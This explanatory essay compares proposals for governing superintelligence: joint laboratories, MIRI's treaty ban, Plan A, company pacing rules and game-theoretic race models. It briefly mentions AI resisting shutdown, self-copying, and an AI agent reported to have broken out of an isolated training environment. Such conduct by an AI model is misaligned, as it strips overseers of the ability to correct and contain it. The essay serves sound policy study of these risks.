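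A simple promise to share would fail because either side could secretly keep a better model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that each government knows it has the most advanced technology. Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, each fitted to one country's politics and values. They would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a government whose rival can run ten thousand times as many copies.

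That last condition would require a large sacrifice from the United States. On the *Blueprint*'s figures, dividing the two countries' present capacity equally would give each 45% of the world total, and the United States would have to give up two-fifths of what it has. The alternative would be to wait for China to catch up.

Goldstein and Salib do not propose banning other laboratories. They count on better staff and more computing power to keep OpenSeek, the joint laboratory, ahead. They also expect it to take more care over safety, but this could conflict with the need to stay ahead. If a private company came close to overtaking OpenSeek, the laboratory would have to speed up or lose the lead that made both governments trust it. Either government could also use what its researchers learned there to build something better in secret, which would bring back the credibility problem. A ban on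 outside development, with inspections, would address both weaknesses and make OpenSeek an exclusive laboratory with two members.

China and the United States have some precedent for working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that academic cooperation between them, and some cooperation in industry, had continued despite limited contact between their governments. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign collaborators for American researchers, although most American work on AI safety has no foreign co-author. Publishing papers together is also a much smaller step than sharing the design of a system that both armed forces want.

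### Would a project founded without China end the race?

Intelsat for AGI would probably reduce racing among the companies and governments inside it. American developers would no longer need to beat one another to AI that can do AI research, and the allies would have less reason to build their own. The effect on China is much less certain. China could join later, and MacAskill kept Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make that easier, but the founders would already have written the rules. To remain in good standing without joining, China would have to stop its most ambitious training runs, accept verification and depend on American-led suppliers for the most advanced AI.

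*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an American bid to reach AGI first could fail, provoke a war, or end with humans losing control of AI. The paper criticises a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who in 2024 urged the United States to build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety, and then negotiate an international regime from a position of strength. The plan assumes that China would not attack while the United States approached superintelligence, that China would accept American terms afterwards, and that the United States would use its lead for safety.

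Intelsat for AGI shares the first step, a decisive lead followed by caution. It deals better with the last assumption because other governments would have a say in the most important decisions. It also offers China benefits from the beginning, whereas Aschenbrenner would bargain after winning the lead. Neither improvement removes the danger of a Chinese attack. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a nuclear-armed state would start a war over a rival's data centres, including that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think the risk would rise sharply if a state could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

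They also doubt that China is racing now. They see none of the secrecy and tight technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and think most talk of a race to superintelligence comes from the United States. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, names OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among those who say that democracies must get there before authoritarian states. If China is not yet racing, an alliance that paid for training runs ten times larger than any other and denied chips to countries that refused its terms might lead it to start.

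More recent reports from China are mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes the heads of Chinese laboratories talking openly about self-improving AI, and the company Zhipu aiming to make its next model "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. In the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, although it did not call for slowing down. None of this amounts to a state programme, but China could probably start one quickly.

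Supporters of an allied project can reply that most of the realistic alternatives would exclude China too. Today's competition between companies already does, and so would an American government project, where fewer people could object to a hostile use of the technology. Belfield argues that a joint project would frighten China less than a national one. It would be hard to persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack, and hard to hide a large training run from them. The partnership could show China its safety tests and open its sites to inspections like those under nuclear arms treaties.

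Inspections are a good answer to the fear of secret projects, but they do less to address fear of the project that everyone can see. If inspections showed China that its rivals were about to gain an overwhelming advantage, China would know when to act. MacAskill and Hadshar expect excluded countries to consider stealing weights, cutting corners on safety or attacking data centres. They want outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises that their sovereignty will be safe. China would find those promises easiest to believe early on, while it could still retaliate if the founders broke them. After an intelligence explosion, it might have no way to enforce them.

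The narrower monopoly would give China less to lose by accepting the limit, since it could keep building AI for science, industry and government. MacAskill argues that outsiders growing richer from such systems would have less reason to race. The offer would appeal least to a government that wanted AI for military power, because it would have to give up the abilities most likely to produce a decisive advantage.

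MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would refuse to admit it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead makes the United States and China the first members of its executive council, on the grounds that no agreement can work without them. But that agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, and two rivals can enforce a halt without teaching each other how to build it.

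In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). jacquesthibs reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", though the Chinese record of the meeting gave little further detail. The dialogue gives both governments a place to discuss limits on training before an allied project begins, though none of this suggests that either would share a laboratory. MacAskill's sequence, in which the founders settle their terms before approaching everyone else, is quicker, but China would first see the offer when the project it fears was already under way.

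## The case for letting nobody build it

A ban with no exemptions would leave no privileged project for China or any other state to fear. But its supporters want it mainly because, if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, any laboratory that builds one will lose control of it, whether the laboratory belongs to a company, an army or a hundred governments. Joint ownership would settle who gives the system orders, which doesn't help if the system doesn't obey them.

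In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), former British defence secretary Des Browne compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A bomb is a tool, so it matters a great deal who holds it. Browne expects a superintelligence to be able to improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown, in which case no owner could be trustworthy enough. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Nobody has done a similarly reassuring calculation for superintelligence, and Browne notes that leading AI scientists warn there is no way in sight to control it.

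### A dilemma about the limit

MAGIC would set a limit for everyone else and exempt itself. Opponents of the exemption argue that it would cause problems wherever the limit was set. If the limit were so low that exceeding it was certainly harmless, governments would want to exceed it for their own important projects and would resent a laboratory that was allowed to. If it were high enough that nobody could be sure exceeding it was harmless, the joint laboratory would not be safe above it either.

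Exempting one laboratory would also make the ban harder to defend in public. People might accept that nobody may build more advanced AI, even to cure cancer or protect their country, because it could kill everyone. They would be much less likely to accept that it is too dangerous for them to build, but that a more responsible group will build it without them.

The dilemma holds only if the danger depends on the system alone, but it also depends on how people develop it. A patient laboratory might be able to handle some AI that a company in a hurry would mishandle, which is the premise of the CIGI plan's third tier. But the laboratory would have to know which systems were too dangerous even for it, and nobody can yet predict this reliably. The dilemma is therefore a strong objection to a laboratory that would pursue superintelligence with present methods, and a weaker one to a laboratory that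 would take a single small step above the limit and stop to study the result. Even a small step might cause resentment, though, if it gave the laboratory's members a military advantage.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In November 2025 four MIRI researchers, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text with commentary. They cite MAGIC as a proposal for a joint global project, and reject it along with the other existing proposals because nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They add that even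 a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. That figure is a common estimate of the risk from AI development in general, so supporters of a single laboratory could reply that a careful developer with no rivals would face a lower risk.

Under the draft, the parties would promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means", and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. The draft includes the second promise because nobody knows how much more progress would produce superintelligence, and someone might create it by accident. It also bans training above 10^24 FLOP, the same figure Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for developers outside MAGIC.

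The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. A limit on computing alone would let AI keep improving through better algorithms. The restricted fields listed in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) include more efficient AI chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Some of this work would be illegal, and some could go ahead under review.

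Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing AI models. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation would remain legal, as would small training runs. The treaty's technical body could authorise runs above the main limit for purposes it judged safe, such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. These exemptions would be for particular purposes, and no institution would get a general right to exceed the limit. This restriction could weaken if a government described an ambitious project as a safety evaluation.

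The executive council would guard against that, since the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. Fundamental changes to the treaty would require the council's consensus, so either country could keep the ban in force as long as both remained parties. A country would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

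Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. They leave the exact conditions for ending it open, but suggest four:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving relevant problems for years;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
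- a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution".

World leaders might add other conditions, such as progress on unemployment or on concentrated power. The fourth condition is the only part of the plan that leaves room for a joint developer. Its wording would fit a national or private project under international inspection as well as a jointly owned laboratory, and Scher and colleagues do not say who would own the developer or whether it would have a monopoly. During the halt, the technical body could test new models to adjust the limits, but it would not build frontier models itself.

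The technical body can also propose higher training limits, which take effect unless a council member objects. The ban could therefore gradually give way to supervised development without any formal decision to end it.

### What MAGIC's co-author argues now

Andrea Miotti, who helped to write the MAGIC proposal and *A Narrow Path*, now campaigns for a prohibition. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), Miotti argues that an international prohibition is "the only solution" because no technical solution is in sight. Under this plan, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on a treaty, whose members could use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who violated it. Miotti writes that no country has an interest in any actor, "including itself", developing superintelligence. The article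 does not propose a laboratory. In September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published by *TIME*, Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, takes the same position. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI* (2026), states the aim of preventing anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its guide for campaigners, lists the laws it wants, none of which would set up a laboratory. They are a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, bans on precursors such as automated AI research, a duty to show that a system will not use forbidden abilities before anyone runs it, and licences for advanced AI.

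However, the guide names *A Narrow Path* as its groundwork, and that plan includes the joint laboratory GUARD. ControlAI has dropped the laboratory from its public case but has not repudiated the plan. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an earlier draft that Miotti co-wrote, also has a ban above a computing limit as its main provision and leaves out MAGIC.

Tactics may explain much of this. ControlAI works by persuading national lawmakers, who can pass a ban at home but cannot set up an international laboratory. A rule with no exceptions is also easier to explain. By August 2026 ControlAI counted more than 125 British lawmakers as supporters, but it has not yet won over the government. When more than seventy MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill banning superintelligence, No 10 replied that this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026)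 reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

### Would a ban last without an approved route?

People who prefer a laboratory argue that a ban only delays superintelligence, and that the delay may end before anyone has made it safe. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have historically cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, the requirement would fall nearly 60,000-fold in ten years, and one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, could achieve in about five hours what today takes a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

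Miotti concedes that the resources needed might become too small to monitor within a few years, and treats this as a reason to act quickly. But if the ban depends on monitoring large data centres, acting early does not help for long unless something also slows improvements in algorithms and chips. One reader of *A Narrow Path* called this its main weakness.

MIRI's answer is the restriction on research. This could work for a while. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers among them could report secret work. However, the draft assumes that the halt begins before anyone has trained an AI that can do much of this research itself. Once such an AI exists, inspectors would also have to control what people did with existing models, which Scher and colleagues say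 would take more invasive measures. Miotti wrote in June that the leading companies were already cutting humans out of AI development, so the simpler version may work only briefly, or it may already be too late for it.

None of this shows that a laboratory would last longer than a total ban. Its monopoly would also depend on stopping everyone else from building advanced AI, and cheaper training would undermine either arrangement. But a laboratory would reduce governments' temptation to cheat or withdraw, because they could expect a share in its work. It might also be far enough ahead to help its members detect a cheat or defend against one.

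An active laboratory would discover better methods, and a leak could give them to people outside it. Under MIRI's draft, nobody could lawfully make those discoveries. Whether a laboratory would make restraint more durable depends on whether the added support from governments would outweigh the risk from leaks.

The ban could also end in another race. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a covert project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. No institution would then be ready to take over. A laboratory that already had staff, rules and members would give those leaders an alternative, though a frightened government might ignore it.

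### A laboratory that has to wait

The two positions are closer if the laboratory exists but may not yet build advanced AI. GUARD would have to wait for a fixed term, but a treaty could instead make a laboratory wait until a separate body found that all of MIRI's conditions were met. Until then, the laboratory would study existing models, develop ways of measuring intelligence and train safety researchers.

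A supporter of the ban could still object that a laboratory with a budget, a large staff and a mission to build advanced AI would want the conditions met and might lobby for a lenient reading of them. If the laboratory already had enough chips, the host government could seize them and start training quickly. The treaty could reduce both risks by letting people with no stake in the laboratory decide whether the conditions had been met, and by withholding large clusters until they were needed.

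Leaving the laboratory until later carries its own risk. Superintelligence would already have begun to look achievable when governments had to settle who owned the laboratory, who staffed it and who could stop it. Each government would then have most to gain from holding out for better terms. Under MIRI's draft, which has two vetoes, holding out could lead to a permanent halt or a withdrawal. Agreeing on the rules would be easier while nobody knew who would benefit from them.

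Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, who opposes a ban, argues that one would lead to a laboratory anyway. In 2025 Browne and more than 800 other public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and public consent. Ball asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it first. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he concluded that the ban would require a "sanctioned venue and institution" to build it, and he thought a consortium of governments would be the worst possible builder.

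Ball is right that someone must build first if the ban is ever to end. But researchers could learn much beforehand from theory and from weaker systems, and a government could license the first builder without owning it. If researchers learned too little, the ban would continue. Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence to come eventually and want the world to be ready for it.

MIRI's draft therefore has much in common with a laboratory that must wait. Both would stop all current attempts at superintelligence, keep useful tools legal, depend on inspectors and allow development to resume under international supervision. MAGIC differs more from MIRI's draft, since it could begin adding capability as soon as it judged its own systems safe.

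They still disagree about whether researchers can solve alignment without building more capable AI. If existing models are enough, a laboratory doesn't need to exceed the limit during the halt. If researchers need stronger systems, either to study or to do some of the work, a strict ban might prolong the ignorance about alignment that justifies it. Scher and colleagues doubt that it is safe to have stronger systems do some of the work. They expect early AGIs to be either too weak to solve alignment quickly or too dangerous to trust with it, and call a plan that relies on them an irresponsible gamble. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also proposes delaying superintelligence, in its case until 2040, but under its plan AI research would continue in public, with dozens of companies at the frontier.

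## The case for several supervised developers

Supporters of allowing several developers agree that AI companies need common rules, and many think the companies should slow down, but they doubt that slowing down requires a merger. Rival laboratories try different methods, so a government can compare their results instead of relying on one developer's account of what is safe. Researchers at one company have the skills to find faults in another's systems and a commercial reason to publicise them. Competition also tends to bring new ideas and lower prices. Governments would only have to regulate firms that already exist, whereas a joint laboratory would have to take over their staff, chips and trade secrets, or do without them.

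### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these considerations in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They compared several Western projects with a single one closely tied to the American government, so their argument applies more directly to plans like Intelsat for AGI than to a laboratory that includes China.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the single project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies too. Competition can also improve safety. Companies might look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals, or build safer products, as far as customers want them and can tell the difference. This last incentive is seriously limited, because customers notice when a chatbot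 gives bad advice but can hardly check whether a model would resist being shut down.

The effect on the race with China could go either way. Pooling all Western chips would speed up the American side and might give it the kind of lead that MacAskill would use to slow down later. But China might merge its own laboratories in response, perhaps faster, or try to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and lost innovation might offset some of the gain in speed. If American leaders had justified the merger as the way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause once they were ahead.

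Hadshar and Davidson are similarly unsure about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from government. But it would be a more attractive target, attacks might begin earlier, and a very large project would have more people and buildings to protect. The American government could also provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop less capable thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China, which has great resources and would be more determined to steal them.

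They object to a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. With no rival selling similar systems, a single project could keep its best models to itself, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also become more entangled with the government, because a president can pay closer attention to one project than to several. Rules could reduce these dangers, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by restricting its political lobbying. But a monopoly would sell good products only as long as the rules held, because it would have no competitors to force it to.

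Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, and are more confident that nobody should be sure it would be good. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and admit that a high enough chance could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely than they do could therefore accept most of their reasoning and still want one developer, if a merger would reduce that risk, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt.

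Supporters of several developers also deny that rising costs make a merger inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could each train their own, split the revenue and still make a profit. A company whose AI had begun to improve itself might still get far ahead of its rivals. To prevent this, governments could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. This would keep several developers in business, but it would also spread powerful models more widely and give thieves more places to steal them from.

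Hadshar and Davidson think how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects. One version they would like people to study would require several companies to get a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI.

### Plan A

*AI 2040* develops a similar idea into an agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 and calls its recommendation "Plan A". The paper is a detailed scenario of what might happen if governments followed that advice. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence.

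The two countries first declare their computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how they could check the declarations. Chip companies and factories would supply only licensed customers, under joint inspection, and sales records would help trace chips already sold. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the whole world then temporarily stops training new models, though data centres can keep running old ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint regulation, and frontier companies must publish their algorithms.

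The plan's term for this openness is "total research transparency". *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as letting anyone see roughly what any AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and run the same experiments. A regulator in Beijing could examine a method under development in California and object to it. Scientists with no stake in a company could test its safety claims.

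*AI 2040* calls for "multiple companies across multiple countries" to move slowly towards superintelligence, with dozens of them catching up with the frontier. In its scenario, governments steer these companies through an arrangement called the "Consortium". The plan keeps the companies separate largely to avoid concentrating power. If the present race continued and the companies somehow managed to align their AI, a tiny group or even one person would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. Kokotajlo concedes that various earlier proposals from the AI safety movement would have concentrated power, and says his group tried hard to avoid this.

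Openness would also weaken the motive to race, because a company that had to publish a better algorithm would gain little by hurrying to find it. But the company would also have less reason to look for one, so Plan A gives up some of the innovation people usually expect from competition. The Consortium deliberately holds back progress in algorithms, because governments cannot recall a published idea, and tries to make most improvement come from larger training runs, which governments can track by counting chips.

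In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter objected that open research would probably lead someone to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter wanted secrecy instead, with the United States and China each stationing officials in the other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then have the algorithm, and either could run it without the other's knowledge. An exclusive laboratory that shared its methods with member governments would face the same problem.

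Growth in computing would need limits too. Under the plan, countries would confine AI-driven industry to monitored economic zones and let their total production of chips and robots grow no more than fourfold a year. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts this would be the hardest part to negotiate.

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" for enforcement. The United States and China could each destroy the other's computing power, but either country would lose its own by doing so.

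The main criticism of Plan A is that it has no procedure for settling disputes before they escalate. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until they agree on a ban. The essay objects that agreements between states are supposed to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes. Neither government would want to give a rival so much power over its economy without knowing how they would resolve their disagreements.

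In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, the essay's author added that the deterrent would be less stable than the nuclear one. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the only warning that a rival's AI was improving dangerously fast might come from experts who disagreed with one another. A country that depended less on chips might also destroy everyone's chips to gain an advantage. A joint laboratory could use a similar deterrent if every member could shut the laboratory down. That would make it hard for one member to turn the laboratory against the others, but any member could stop the laboratory's work over an unrelated quarrel.

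Kokotajlo answered that even this loose arrangement would significantly improve on the present situation, and offered to adopt a better structure if someone proposed one. That is a reasonable reply to people who would leave the race as it is, but it is less effective against the CIGI plan, which at least specifies which council would decide.

The critic also worried about surveillance. Inspectors would have physical access to nearly all AI computing, and in the scenario nearly all business and politics runs on AI. The plan's guarantee that companies will not keep users' data covers computing power equal to only 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, and the plan allows the equivalent of up to 100 billion with no such guarantee. Kokotajlo replied that the alternatives would be worse, because AI would be easier to abuse with fewer companies and less public scrutiny. Having several developers makes it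 harder for one company to misuse what it knows about its customers, but offers little protection against governments that monitor all the developers.

A columnist at Semafor thought the plan read a bit like a fairy tale about leaders setting aside their own interests. The AI Futures Project's later *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a more modest beginning, in which domestic regulation might come before an international agreement. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo favoured regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

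### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American companies made milder proposals in late 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower growth in capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises what it would require of companies at or near the frontier:

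- They would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed outside testers would examine models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
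- Nobody could train or deploy a model beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei wants to keep several AI companies because he thinks they can pull one another towards better practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment, where he asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. This is plausible, but it is a chief executive's account of his own strategy. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

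Developers would by law have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who has to stop, because slowing down is not enough. He assumes, optimistically by his own account, that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would follow once self-improvement took off. Anthropic's voluntary waits would then add a total of only twelve weeks, while the legally required waits would add between twelve and eighteen months.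 The longer delay could make a real difference, but only if Congress passed such a law, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

OpenAI also wants to keep competition. In its statement *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose shared limits on superintelligence but say that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do.

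OpenAI's experience supports its argument for common rules. According to Constantin, the company paused work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of an isolated training environment, and says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. OpenAI's *AI policy window* promises that the company will develop standards with other laboratories, with or without government support. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked for a firmer, jointly negotiated agreement on pace that third parties could verify.

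### Racing up to the limit

Supporters of an exclusive laboratory can reply that supervised rivals will still race up to whatever limit the rules set. The first company to reach that limit wins customers and investors, and then has a strong incentive to press for a higher one. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited longer than the law required could quickly fall behind. More developers also mean more chances of a disastrous mistake. If each of ten developers had an independent 1% chance of making one, the chance of at least one such mistake would be nearly 10%.

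New entrants would add to the problem. The Oxford *Blueprint* proposes a joint laboratory to preserve its members' sovereignty and give them more weight in AI governance before the dominance of two AI powers becomes entrenched. It cites Airbus as one precedent, and like Airbus, the laboratory would be one more competitor trying to catch up if nothing else changed. Under common supervision, though, it would give other countries their own experts, who could check what American and Chinese companies said about their systems.

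Private developers would still race under an exclusive laboratory, but only up to a limit that the MAGIC proposal would keep lowering. Under Plan A and the companies' proposals, the limit would rise as safety improved, so developers would keep racing towards superintelligence. Voluntary limits leave a company free to rush to the next threshold and argue that its safeguards are good enough. A regulator that decided when everyone could move on would reduce the advantage of arriving early, and Plan A's duty to publish research would reduce it further. But if the agreement behind Plan A collapsed, dozens of companies would already know how to build the most advanced systems, and the race would resume with more competitors than before.

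## Would one developer be safer than several?

Supporters of an exclusive laboratory expect a developer without rivals to take fewer risks. Economists and political scientists have examined this idea with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In most of their models, rivalry can push developers to give up safety. The models differ on how the danger changes as the number of rivals falls, and they largely leave out the risks that a monopoly would add.

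### The race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

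A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is high, capability matters more than risk-taking. When *μ* = 1, the largest possible difference in capability gives a team the same advantage as dropping every precaution.

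Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, since the winner's AI works with probability *s* and the team gains an extra *e* if that AI is its own. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*. The cost is *ε*/*n*, the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

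*s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, every team keeps full safety and the risk is zero. The formula applies only to two or more teams, since a lone team has nobody to beat and no reason to give up any safety.

The result changes when teams know their capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams are less careful. The overall risk is 1 − *μn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) when *μ* is below *en* − *e* + 1. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. At any higher level of safety, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. The overall risk is then 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *μ* is below *e*, and a longer formula applies above that.

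With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Enmity (*e*) | One team | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Their own only | 1 | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 0% | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 67% |

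Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Disaster is then likely only when even the best team is weak, which is less likely with five teams than with two. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Lower enmity always helps, and in the fourth row it makes two teams as safe as one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through joint projects and shared technology, and reducing the number of teams through mergers.

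The zeros in the one-team column depend on the assumption that any team willing to go slowly can make its AI completely safe. Suppose full precautions work only with probability *q*. Teams would choose the same *s* as before, but the risk would become 1 − *qs*. In the first row of the table, *q* = 0.8 gives a risk of 20% for one team, 60% for two and 84% for five. With *q* = 0.1, the figures are 90%, 95% and 98%. A monopoly therefore helps most if careful developers can usually make advanced AI safe, but helps little if nobody knows how, which is why supporters of a total ban refuse to exempt anyone.

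### How later models change the result

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* uses a model in which the leader can lose, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive. In this model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Openness between developers is therefore less dangerous than the 2013 paper suggested, unless the race is very close and a narrow lead decides it.

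The effect of the number of developers on safety is less settled. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who each deploy their own version of a technology and compete for a prize. A catastrophe follows if the most reckless version crosses an unknown threshold. A single developer is safest in this model. With several, the reward for slightly loosening restrictions is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This factor falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. If players value winning much less than they fear catastrophe, two rivals are the worst case.

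*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a different result by modelling firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, which raises the risk. When there are few firms, extra resources can make each one safer, because it can do more safety work alongside development. When there are many, firms may race even if they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

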